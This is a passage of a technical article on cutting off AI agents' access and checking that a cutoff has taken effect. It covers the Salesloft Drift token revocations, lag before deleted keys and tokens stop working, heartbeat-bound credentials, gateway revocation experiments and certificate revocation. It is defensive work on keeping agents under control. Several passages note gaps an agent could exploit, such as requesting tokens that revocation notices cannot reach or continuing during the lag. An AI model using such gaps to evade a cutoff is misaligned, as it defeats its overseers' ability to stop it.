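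Gravitee's finding that 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live incident may be the most useful of these figures for someone planning a cutoff. Only 52% reported an incident in the past year, so the two questions probably covered different periods or different groups. The 58% figure also doesn't show what else stopped when respondents revoked access. A case in which outsiders could watch the revocations happen provides better evidence of that.

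### The Salesloft Drift revocations

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to question potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, also sells other sales software. Many of these companies had given Drift OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records.

From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these accounts, according to Google's notice on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Okta says more than 700 companies were exposed. Drift itself hadn't malfunctioned, but the companies involved cut it off from everyone's data, as they would have had to do if it had.

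They did so in several rounds:

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens | Customers that had connected Drift to Salesforce, until they logged in again |
| 28 August | Google revoked the tokens of Drift's email feature and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace, its office software | Customers that had connected Drift to Google Workspace |
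| 28 August | Salesforce disabled its connections to all Salesloft products | Also customers that used Salesloft's other software with Salesforce, whether or not they had Drift |
| 2 September | Salesloft announced that it would soon take Drift offline | All Drift customers, including those that had never connected it to Salesforce |
| 7 September | Salesloft announced that its connection to Salesforce was working again | Drift remained cut off |

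In the first round, Drift asked administrators to "re-authenticate their Salesforce connection", which would have given Drift new tokens (notice quoted by IT Brew, 2025). Eight days later, Salesforce went much further, telling customers they could not connect "via any Salesloft apps until further notice" (notice quoted by Salesforce Ben).

Customers of Salesloft's other products therefore lost their link to Salesforce for about ten days, from 28 August to 7 September, because of a theft through a product that some of them didn't use. Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* reports that Salesforce left Drift out when it restored the other connections. By then, according to Salesforce Ben, Salesloft had also announced the shutdown of the whole Drift product, including for customers with no link to Salesforce. The figure of 700 counts companies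 whose data the thieves could reach, so it doesn't measure the size of this outage, which also affected companies with no known theft.

The later rounds had some justification, because the first had been too narrow. Salesloft had first indicated that the theft affected only customers with a Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The revocation on 20 August had covered the Salesforce connection, but Google didn't revoke the email tokens until eight days later. Once it was clear that nobody had a reliable list of what the thieves held, Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. With a complete inventory, Salesloft could have revoked every Drift token on the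 first day, and Salesforce would have had less reason to cut off the other products.

Revoking Drift's tokens also couldn't recover the records the thieves had already copied. They searched those records for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service, which customers often paste into support requests. According to Okta, the records taken from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, contained 104 API tokens. Cloudflare learned of the breach only on 23 August, three days after the first revocation, and each of those tokens remained valid until somebody revoked it separately. The inventory therefore has to include the credentials an agent can read as well as those it uses.

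The consequences spread to companies that had never dealt with Drift. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, had to find out which of its suppliers used Drift. It also urged all its customers to replace any credentials they might have shared with it in a support case. Even a customer with a complete list of its own agents would still have had to check its support cases for shared credentials.

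### Revoking by type at GitHub

Until August 2026, the emergency "kill switch" on GitHub, where many companies store and edit their source code, revoked all of a user's credentials at once. An administrator can now revoke one type at a time, for one user or across the company, as GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* explains. The types include personal access tokens, which users create for their own scripts; SSH keys, which programmers' computers use to log in; and the tokens that other applications use to act for a user.

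Suppose a programmer has authorised a coding agent through one of those applications. Stopping the agent with the old switch would have locked out the programmer too. Now the company can revoke the application tokens and leave the SSH key alone, so the programmer can keep working. The administrator can also either delete the credentials or only withdraw their authorisation under the company's single sign-on, the common login that governs access to its code. GitHub emails the affected users and records each action in its audit log, which helps the company find out afterwards whom it cut off.

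Revoking one type of credential still may not isolate a single agent. If the programmer has authorised three applications that use the same type, revoking it stops all three. If the coding agent can also read the programmer's SSH key, it can keep working with that key. The company can make the new control much more useful by reserving one type of credential for agents and forbidding them to use the others. An administrator can then stop all the agents on GitHub without stopping the programmers, even before anyone has identified the faulty agent.

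## Making a revocation take effect and proving that it has

Services can keep accepting a key for seconds, minutes or a whole day after an administrator deletes it, even though it usually disappears from the administrator's screen at once. The administrator often can't see which services have stopped accepting it. Anyone revoking credentials needs to know how long this delay can last for each kind of credential, and what evidence would show that it is over.

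### How long a deleted key keeps working

A deleted API key can keep working for a while, even though the organisation that issued it also checks it. A large provider checks keys on many servers around the world, and a deletion reaches them at different times. Leon measured this delay for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The key kept working for nearly 8 minutes in the quickest trial and nearly 23 in the slowest, with a median of about 16.

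Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Success rates also varied by region. When Leon sent requests from machines in three regions, the median over the whole period was about 49% from the United States and Europe but 22% from Singapore. If an administrator tries the deleted key once and gets an error, that shows only that one server rejected it. An agent that tries again or sends requests from elsewhere may still get through.

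How long a deleted key kept working depended heavily on its type. Google's service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves, stopped working about 5 seconds after deletion, and its newer keys for the Gemini models stopped after about a minute. Leon cites Eduard Agavriloae's earlier finding that a deleted key for Amazon's cloud could still create new credentials for 4 seconds. Software can create credentials in that time, and deleting the key doesn't delete them. After deleting a key, the company should therefore also look for credentials created with it around the time of the cutoff.

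Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix", apparently because it regards the delay as a known property of the system. Leon advises treating a deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's usage during that time. Even 30 minutes may be too short, since sending requests faster might have revealed slow servers that Leon's test missed. Google's usage graph also groups refused requests from all deleted keys under one label, so an investigator can't easily tell whether the agent is still sending requests or a forgotten program is using an old key.

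If the invoice agent's model provider behaved like this, the agent could keep choosing actions for 23 minutes after the company deleted the agent's key. The company can't shorten that delay during the emergency, but where a provider offers several types of key, it can choose one beforehand that stops working sooner after deletion.

### What happens after the identity provider revokes a token

The identity provider that issues an access token is usually separate from the service that checks it, such as an email service. When an administrator revokes the token, the identity provider records the revocation, which then has to reach the service. The OAuth revocation standard (Lodderstedt et al.) requires the token to become invalid immediately, but notes that the change may reach some servers before others. The standard also gives the identity provider no way to notify the service. A service that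 checks each token with the identity provider will still detect the revocation, but one that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept the token until it expires.

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a blog post on tests by the security company ERNW, reports that Entra, which many companies use, supports neither the standard revocation request nor the standard way for a service to ask about a token. When an administrator disables an account and revokes its sessions, Entra stops issuing new tokens, but an ordinary access token the agent already holds can work for up to 90 more minutes. Microsoft says that checking every request with the issuer would create extra traffic that is too expensive at its scale. A draft standard for publishing a list of revoked tokens, which services would download regularly, expired without being adopted.

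### Notifying the services

An identity provider can also notify services of a revocation without waiting for them to ask, using two specifications from the OpenID Foundation. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages, such as a notice that a user's session is over. The Shared Signals Framework defines how to deliver them. The sender can push each message as the event happens, or the receiver can poll, regularly collecting any waiting messages.

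Microsoft's version is called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra notifies participating services. The next time the user's program presents a token to one of these services, the service refuses it even though it hasn't expired. The program must then ask Entra for a new one, and Entra can refuse.

Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Insinuator reports three measurements for each type of event at four services. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to 5 minutes, even when an administrator had revoked the sessions explicitly. Microsoft Graph, a common programming interface to Microsoft's services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three measurements can't establish a worst case, so a company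 should plan for the 15-minute delay Microsoft warns of.

The bigger weakness is that few services appear to support these notices. ERNW obtained tokens for 780 Microsoft services and could read 740 of the tokens. Only 33 of those carried the mark that shows support. Azure Key Vault, which stores companies' passwords and keys, and Azure Resource Manager, which controls their cloud machines, showed no sign of support. An agent with access to either could do serious damage while an administrator believed it had lost access.

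Even at the 33 services, the program requesting a token chooses whether the notices can revoke it. Insinuator points out that a thief with a stolen refresh token can ask for an ordinary token. An agent that can change how its software logs in could do the same. This weakens the main attraction of revocation, which is that it doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

Coverage is even narrower for agents that log in under their own identity. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, software identities get these notices only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the developer has opted in. The feature excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure creates and manages for the customer. The three events that trigger a notice are an administrator disabling the identity, an administrator deleting it, and Microsoft's risk detection rating it as high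 risk.

The notices may also fail where an administrator expects them to work. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes deleting the identity of Graph Explorer, a tool for trying out requests to Graph. The existing token kept working for up to 24 hours after Entra issued it. This was one practitioner's informal test, and Graph Explorer isn't a company's own business application, which is the kind Microsoft supports. Still, it is a good reason to test the agent's own setup before relying on it.

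Microsoft extends token lifetimes to as much as 28 hours in sessions covered by the notices, reasoning that it no longer needs to rely on expiry to end access. ERNW found these long tokens at 7 of the 33 services. If a notice is lost, a long token can leave access open for much longer. Suppose notices normally take a minute, and administrators revoke tokens at random points in their lifetimes. A one-hour token without notices lasts another 30 minutes on average, while a 28-hour token whose notice is lost lasts another 14 hours. The long token stops working sooner on average only if fewer than about one notice in 29 is lost, and in the worst case it lasts 28 hours instead of one. Companies can avoid the problem by setting a sign-in frequency rule in Entra, which brings these tokens back to between 60 and 90 minutes.

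Narrowing an agent's permissions can take longer than cutting it off. Changes to group membership and access policies may take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange and SharePoint, and Microsoft advises administrators who need a change to apply sooner to revoke the user's sessions as well. Reversing a mistake also takes time, because even if an administrator disables an account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically recognise the account again after 15 minutes and Exchange after 35 to 40.

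A company's identity provider also can't revoke tokens issued by other organisations' services. An employee may log in to a chat service through the company's provider, for example, but the chat service then issues its own tokens. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposed a standard way for one organisation to ask another to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. The draft never gained formal standing at the IETF, the body that standardises OAuth, and it expired in August 2026. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, note that the draft distinguishes accepting a request from completing it, and allows an optional notice of completion. But a request counts as complete once the issuer has revoked the tokens, even without proof from the services where an agent would use them.

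### Credentials that need constant renewal

All these methods depend on a message reaching someone. A different design makes the credential stop working unless a message keeps arriving. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies it to an agent that creates sub-agents:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent agent signs a short message called a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to its sub-agents.
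2. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number.
3. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat, using its own private key.
4. The service checks both signatures and refuses any heartbeat more than three periods old. For this it needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

To cut off all the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent. Nobody has to find them or contact the services. The longest a sub-agent can continue is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus one interval, plus any error in the service's clock:

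lag ≤ 30 s + 10 s + clock error

The extra interval comes from counting in whole periods. If the operator stops the parent at the start of a period, just after it sends a heartbeat, that heartbeat remains valid for the rest of that period and the next three, 40 seconds in all. In a test with these settings, Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. A service whose clock was 30 seconds behind accepted heartbeats for 70 seconds.

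Deochake also tested the scheme on agents that used a real language model. With settings shortened to limit the lag to 20 seconds, five workers made 48 more tool calls in the 11.9 seconds after the operator stopped their parent, and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. In another test, Deochake told a worker to ignore all authentication errors. The worker kept trying, but the services refused all ten of its calls.

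The paper's headline claim, a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, comes from dividing 3,600 seconds by 40. The 3,600 seconds are the full life of a one-hour token at a service that never checks it with the issuer. A service that does check could refuse a revoked token at the next request, sooner than heartbeats would. Heartbeats work better when the service can't reach the issuer, because the agent's access still ends on time.

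Legitimate agents also stop when their heartbeats fail to arrive. In a simulation, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, and 1.24% when it lost 30%. The simulation treats each loss as independent, but if the parent crashes or its network fails, all its sub-agents lose their heartbeats at once and stop within a minute. Sending heartbeats in advance reduces this risk, but a sub-agent with ten minutes' supply could then continue for about ten minutes after a cutoff.

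The scheme has two other limits. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can keep making heartbeats that the services accept until the key is revoked by conventional means, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware. The scheme is also weaker at stopping one sub-agent while sparing the others. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent, but every sub-agent receives the same heartbeat, so another could forward it. The paper itself proposes such forwarding as one way to deliver heartbeats.

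The choice between these designs comes down largely to what happens when communication breaks:

| How the service decides | Lag when everything works | When messages don't get through |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer at every use | Until the next request | Refuses everyone, including legitimate users |
| Checks only signature and expiry date | The rest of the token's life | No change |
| Receives notices of revocation | Seconds to minutes | Accepts the revoked token for the rest of its life |
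| Requires a recent heartbeat | Up to 40 seconds with ten-second heartbeats | Refuses the cut-off agent on time, and legitimate agents too |

### A notice that arrived and changed nothing

A company that relies on notices will want to know when it can call a revocation complete. Liu and colleagues studied agents that reach their tools through gateways, programs that allow or refuse each tool call. To save time, the gateways remember which agents have permission. The paper divides a revocation into six stages:

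| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set period |

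Under this definition, a revocation is complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway has reached both C4 and C5. Stages C1 to C3 show only that the notice is on its way.

To test what can go wrong in between, the researchers built a system of 16 machines in one Amazon cloud region. Eight were gateways, and the other eight ran the identity provider Keycloak and its database, two receivers for revocation notices, a file service, a database service, a program that made the tool calls, and a controller that introduced the fault. Each receiver passed notices on to four gateways.

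The experiment had 30 blocks, each containing a normal revocation and one with a fault. Half the blocks began with the normal revocation and half with the faulty one. In both cases the researchers opened a real Keycloak session, logged it out so that Keycloak sent a revocation notice, and then made the same 225 tool calls through the gateways. To create the fault, they blocked only the path from the second receiver to its four gateways. Everything else still worked, including the path from Keycloak to that receiver. After each fault, the researchers restored the path and made the calls again.

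In the normal runs, the gateways refused every call. In the faulty runs, the second receiver acknowledged and stored the notice every time, yet its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them in each block, or 49.78% of the block's 225 calls. Each allowed call took effect, creating 56 files and 56 database records per block. Once the researchers restored the path, the gateways refused every call again. A repeat of all 30 blocks on a second set of 16 machines gave exactly the same counts.

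The 49.78% follows from the experiment's design. The researchers deliberately cut off half the gateways, and those gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls. The identical results show that the system behaved predictably, but Liu and colleagues note that the results don't indicate how often such a path breaks in real systems.

The experiment does establish that records up to C3 can't show whether the revocation worked, because the sender's and receivers' records looked the same either way. Anyone who sees only those records must give the same answer in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

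The researchers then let a live agent choose its own calls. They used an existing benchmark agent, running on gpt-4.1-mini, with ten tasks involving files and databases. In each run, they revoked the agent's session after its first tool call. In the normal case, 17 of 20 runs made a total of 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, 18 of 20 runs made a total of 344 further calls, which all went through and produced 145 changes to files or databases.

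The two call counts can't be used as a rate either, because the fault raised the number of calls. The agent soon stopped when its calls were refused but kept working when they succeeded. It also completed only 4 of 60 task runs correctly. The test does show that a real agent will keep making changes after a revocation notice is stored if the gateways haven't acted on it.

A second delivery route may not repair the fault. Keycloak can push notices or hold them for receivers to collect, but once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak marks it as delivered and stops holding it for collection. A system could instead start the repair when a gateway's receipt is missing, provide an independent record of revocations to read, or keep each notice pending until the gateways have enforced it. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways and 20% of notices suppressed, a system that pushed notices and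 had a separate repair route let through fewer than one revoked call per gateway, compared with about 51 for a different system that polled a log. With 50% of notices suppressed, the system with the repair route exceeded the message limit the researchers had set in advance, while the polling system stayed within it.

Receipts from every gateway still don't fully prove that a revocation is complete. The researchers wrote eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted a stored notice as proof of completion wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that required all the gateway receipts wrongly passed five, in which a forbidden action had already got through, some evidence was missing or the observation period hadn't ended. The researchers chose the cases, so these counts show which errors are possible but not how common they are.

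### Work that has already passed the check

A block can refuse only requests that reach it after it takes effect. It won't stop work already under way, including whatever the agent's own software is doing at that moment.

Khan tested what happens to an action in progress when somebody cancels the run or its time runs out:

| Framework | Action in progress after cancellation | Action in progress after a timeout |
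|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Can still take effect | Can still take effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Can still take effect | Didn't take effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Can still take effect | Can still take effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Can still take effect | Didn't take effect; the software refuses to set timeouts on tools it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI | Can still take effect | Takes effect, and only then does the software report the timeout |
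| LangGraph.js | Can still take effect | Can still take effect |

In the five Python frameworks, the late action came from a tool running in a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach. In three of them, cancellation worked for tools written to be interruptible. In LangGraph.js, even those tools finished their work. An operator who sees "cancelled" can't tell which kind of tool was running.

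Pausing an agent for human approval can fail in a similar way. Five of the six frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, any other action the agent had planned for the same step went ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval took place during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. In tests of unmodified frameworks with real models, on tasks Khan had written to provoke the problem, it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise.

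Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it. The bank in the invoice example could be this gate for payments. If the bank blocks the agent at 6 pm, a payment order that the agent's software sends a second later will fail, whatever the framework's screen shows.

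An order the bank accepted a second before 6 pm can still go through after the token that started it is revoked, and Zhu and Wang explain why. A service checks the token when it puts a job in its queue, but may not check it again when it runs the job. Similarly, a service that has made a reservation can complete the transaction later without checking the original token. A delegated token is a separate credential with its own expiry date, so revoking the original token may leave the delegated one valid.

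Cutting off everything that descends from the invoice agent would also stop any checks the sub-agent does for the purchasing department. To avoid this, Zhu and Wang propose recording, for each job, every set of authorisations that would be enough to permit it, and which set the job is actually using. After the invoice agent loses its authority, its jobs fall into two groups:

- If the purchasing department's authorisation is enough by itself for a job, the system can switch the job to it, after a fresh decision that this authorisation covers exactly the work that remains. Until the switch, the job counts as the invoice agent's.
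- If a job needs both authorisations, it can't continue, because one of them is gone.

This avoids interrupting the purchasing department's work without letting the invoice agent's other jobs continue under its name. It also requires records that few companies keep, as the surveys of agent inventories suggest.

In this scheme, the issuer first withdraws the authority, so nobody can create new credentials under it. Each service then installs its own block, which Zhu and Wang call a fence, at the last point where it can still refuse an action. An agent can still get work accepted between these two steps, so each service has to list what it accepted before its fence went up.

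Even if each service gives a complete list of the jobs it holds for the agent, the lists can miss a job in transit between services. Suppose the accounting system has just sent a payment job to the bank and reports that it has none left, while the bank reports none because the job hasn't arrived yet. The payment may still go ahead. To rule this out, the company has to match every job that one service sent with a record of what the receiving service did with it.

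Some services won't provide such records, so Zhu and Wang use three verdicts: complete, not complete and indeterminate. If the bank doesn't reply, the company doesn't know whether the agent can still pay. With only two verdicts, the company would have to treat the silence as success, which is dangerous, or as proof that the agent is still active, which could lead it to shut down much more than necessary. A timeout doesn't change "indeterminate" to "complete". Evidence that the agent still has a working route makes the verdict "not complete", no matter how much other evidence is missing.

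A revocation that is "complete" in this sense covers only the services on the list, and it doesn't undo anything they accepted before their fences took effect.

### Checking the invoice agent's cutoff

Suppose the company orders the cutoff at 6 pm on Monday. It revokes the agent's tokens, deletes its API key and asks the bank to refuse the agent's payment orders, leaving alone the certificate that the payroll program shares. (If the company had revoked the certificate, it would also need to find out whether the bank checks for that.) The agent's last email token dates from 5.40 pm and lasts an hour. At 8 pm, the person in charge goes through the evidence:

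| Evidence to collect | What it means for the invoice agent | Position at 8 pm |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of services and credentials, and a period to watch | Email, files, accounting system, model provider and bank; the employee's login that the agent can use; until Wednesday evening | Ready |
| The issuers' records | The times at which the identity provider revoked the tokens and login sessions and the model provider deleted the key | Complete |
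| Refusals at every service | Harmless test requests with the old credentials, repeated from several places for at least 30 minutes in the case of the API key | All refused, except that the bank has only acknowledged the company's request |
| No replacement credentials | Each issuer's list of credentials created shortly before or after 6 pm | None found |
| Every delegated credential accounted for | The sub-agent's token for invoice work refused; its work for purchasing moved to that department's authorisation | Complete |
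| Work accepted earlier | Scheduled jobs on the company's server; the bank's list of pending orders | No jobs on the server; no list from the bank |
| No late actions | The services' own logs and the bank statement, since the agent's log may be incomplete | None in email, files or accounting; bank unknown |

The email token expired at 6.40 pm, so by 8 pm the email service would refuse it even if no notice of the revocation had arrived. If the service issued 28-hour tokens, the token wouldn't expire until 9.40 pm on Tuesday, and before then the company would need the refused test request as evidence that the revocation had taken effect.

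The verdict at 8 pm is "indeterminate", because the bank has confirmed neither the block nor the list of pending orders. Suppose it replies at 9 pm that the block took effect at 6.20 pm and that two of the agent's orders are pending, Tuesday's transfer and one the bank accepted at 6.10 pm. The bank's lag would then be up to 20 minutes. Both orders predate the block, so the verdict can still be "complete" if the watching period ends without any new action. The money will still move, however, unless the bank withdraws the orders. If the list also contained an order from 6.30 pm, the block would have failed, and the verdict would be "not complete" even if every other service had refused the agent.

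## Revoking certificates

On Monday evening the company left the invoice agent's bank certificate active, because the payroll program uses it too. If the company had asked the certificate authority to revoke it, the authority would have recorded its serial number as revoked, but the certificate would not have changed. The bank would have refused it only after learning of the revocation from another source.

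### How a checking service learns of a revocation

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates an authority has revoked. Each certificate normally carries the address of its list. A service checking a certificate downloads the list, looks for the serial number, and can reuse the list until it expires, usually within a day. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found one list of 76 megabytes. The median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes, and a program had to download all of it to look up one serial number.

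With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the checking service instead asks the authority about a single certificate and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange takes less than a kilobyte, but the authority's server has to be up, and the authority learns who is connecting to whom. Each answer has an expiry date, typically days away, and a bank that has stored a "good" answer may accept the certificate until then, even if the authority has since revoked it. In a variant called stapling, a website fetches the answer in advance and sends it to visitors with its certificate.

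Browsers can also carry a compressed list. Liu, Tome and colleagues proposed building one from a Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a revoked certificate but wrongly flags some valid ones. A browser would have to check the full list whenever the filter flagged a certificate. CRLite, a design from 2017, removes these false alarms. Public logs record nearly every website certificate, so whoever builds the filter can test it on all of them beforehand. The valid certificates that the first filter wrongly flags go into a second filter, the second filter's mistakes go into a third, and so on until no mistakes remain.

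Mozilla turned CRLite on for desktop Firefox users in 2025, using Clubcards, a more compact successor to the original filters. Clubcards divide the certificates into groups and encode each group separately, and a few megabytes now cover the public web. The browser does the lookup on the user's own machine, so nobody can watch or block it. But the method needs a complete public record of certificates, and many agents use certificates from a company's private authority, which aren't in the public logs.

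An authority can also issue certificates that last only a few days and stop an agent by refusing to renew them. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the industry's rules, which exempt short-lived certificates from the duty to revoke within 24 hours (quoted in DigiCert, 2024). Since March 2026, "short-lived" has meant seven days or less. A week is still a long time for an agent that can pay invoices, so the company would need certificates with a much shorter life to do without revocation.

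### When the status is unavailable

Sometimes a program tries to check whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, because the authority's server is down or something is blocking the connection. The certificate standard calls the status "undetermined" and doesn't specify what the program should do next. Many browsers have accepted the certificate anyway, which is known as soft-fail. Refusing it is called hard-fail.

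Browser makers chose soft-fail mainly for reliability. Under hard-fail, a fault at any authority would make its customers' websites unreachable, and users would blame the browser, especially if a less careful browser opened the same page. Browser makers also argued that hard-fail would turn the authorities' servers into single points of failure and attractive targets for attack. heise's *Schedule published* describes those servers as notoriously overloaded and unstable.

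The drawback is that someone who steals a website's private key and intercepts a visitor's traffic to use it can usually block the status check too. According to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, the Google engineer Adam Langley made this argument against online checks, and Chrome stopped making them for most certificates. Liu, Tome and colleagues instead wanted browsers to hard-fail, which would warn users and put pressure on authorities with unreliable servers. They thought ordinary content-delivery networks could handle the load.

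Soft-fail is less dangerous at the bank. The bank's status check doesn't cross any network the agent controls, so the agent would have difficulty blocking it. The agent would get in only if the authority's server happened to be down.

Website owners could once ask for hard-fail by using a certificate marked "Must-Staple", which browsers were supposed to reject unless a fresh OCSP response came with it. Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that few wanted this, because it made a site's availability depend on a server the owner didn't control. WordPress VIP reports in *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) that it looked for active customers with such certificates and found none.

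### What researchers found in 2014 and 2015

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many web servers use for encrypted connections. An attacker could read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. The owner of every affected server needed to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

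Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), measured how many certificates website owners replaced and revoked after the Heartbleed bug was announced. They took 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet, picked out 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular sites, and worked out which servers had been vulnerable. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. When owners did replace a certificate, they left the old one valid in 60% of cases.

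The authorities don't seem to have caused the delay, since they had updated more than 95% of their lists within the previous day. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, even right after the announcement, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act. Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, thought many administrators hadn't understood that a new certificate doesn't cancel the old one. The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. If somebody copies the invoice agent's private key and the company only issues the agent a new certificate, the thief can keep using the old one.

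A year later, Liu, Tome and colleagues tracked revocations as far as the browser. They collected about 5.1 million valid certificates from 74 scans between October 2013 and March 2015, and downloaded the certificate authorities' revocation lists daily from October 2014. Authorities had revoked more than 8% of the unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, but less than 1% of those that servers were still using.

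For the browser tests, the researchers set up their own certificate authority and prepared 244 test cases, varying which certificates were revoked and which status servers were unreachable. They ran these on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser in its default settings both made every check and refused the certificate whenever the status was unavailable. Internet Explorer came closest. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation at all. Chrome came with a short list of important revocations, but only 41,105 (0.35%) of the 11.5 million revoked certificates in the study ever appeared on it.

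### The position in 2025 and 2026

Those browser results are now out of date, and OCSP itself is being phased out. Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates on 7 May 2025, as announced in its *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates*. It shut down its OCSP servers that August and now publishes only revocation lists. Let's Encrypt said it did this mainly because a government could force an authority to record who visits which site, and because running the servers took considerable resources every year. Google's certificate authority planned a similar change but postponed it to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop relying on OCSP, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

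Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to lower the maximum for public website certificates in stages, from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. This limits the damage when a revocation goes unnoticed, but even in 2029 a service that ignores revocation could accept a stolen certificate for more than six weeks. The timetable doesn't cover private certificate authorities, which can set any lifetime.

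### Programs that are not browsers

An agent usually connects through the standard library of its programming language, and these libraries do less than browsers to check for revoked certificates. Python's and Node.js's check only if the developer supplies a list of revoked certificates, and Go's has no automatic check. If an authority revoked the certificate of a hijacked tool server, an agent built on one of these libraries would probably keep using the server.

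Revoking an agent's certificate cuts the agent off only if the software it connects to checks for revocation. Two common web servers, nginx and Apache, can require a certificate from every client, but they check whether it has been revoked only if an administrator has set this up. An administrator who uses a revocation list must also keep replacing the file and reloading the server. Otherwise, the server keeps accepting newly revoked certificates until the old list expires, and then refuses every client.

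Some other programs depended on OCSP. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (2024) predicted that people visiting websites wouldn't notice the change but that "some non-browser software might be" affected. Engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, then reported that new certificates without an OCSP address were causing trouble on their live systems. So a company can't assume that a service checks for revocation, or that a check that worked last year still works. It can test this by revoking a spare certificate and trying to connect with it.

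### Let's Encrypt in March 2020

Domain owners can publish a CAA record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domain. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt discovered that it hadn't been checking these records properly. If a request covered several domains that needed a second check, its software checked one of them repeatedly instead of checking each one. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) reports that about 3 million certificates were possibly affected, 2.6% of those active. Under the industry's rules, Let's Encrypt had until 03:00 UTC on 5 March to revoke them all.

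Let's Encrypt considered wrongful certificates very unlikely and asked the browser makers for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it doesn't grant exemptions and that the authority has to decide whether revoking would do more harm than waiting. According to the authority's report to Mozilla, *Let's Encrypt: Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug* (2020), it had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%, by the deadline and left 1,336,893 valid. Its scans showed that 65% of the remainder were still in use, and it didn't yet know about the others.

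Let's Encrypt gave first priority to revoking 445 certificates for domains whose records prohibited it from issuing them, because those were the most likely to have been issued wrongly. Owners had already replaced nearly all the other certificates it revoked, so revoking those broke nothing.

The report's main argument for waiting was that error pages would teach users unsafe habits. People who saw one would look up how to get around it, and the top search result for Firefox's message told them to turn off revocation checking. Few would turn it back on. Others would learn to click past warnings, including those that protect them from real attacks.

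From then on, Let's Encrypt searched twice a week for certificates that their owners had replaced, and revoked the ones it found. By 27 April, 327,352 were still valid, compared with the 604,812 it would have expected if it had just let them expire. By 29 May, none were still valid. Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted only 90 days, which limited how long the delay could go on.

### DigiCert in July 2024

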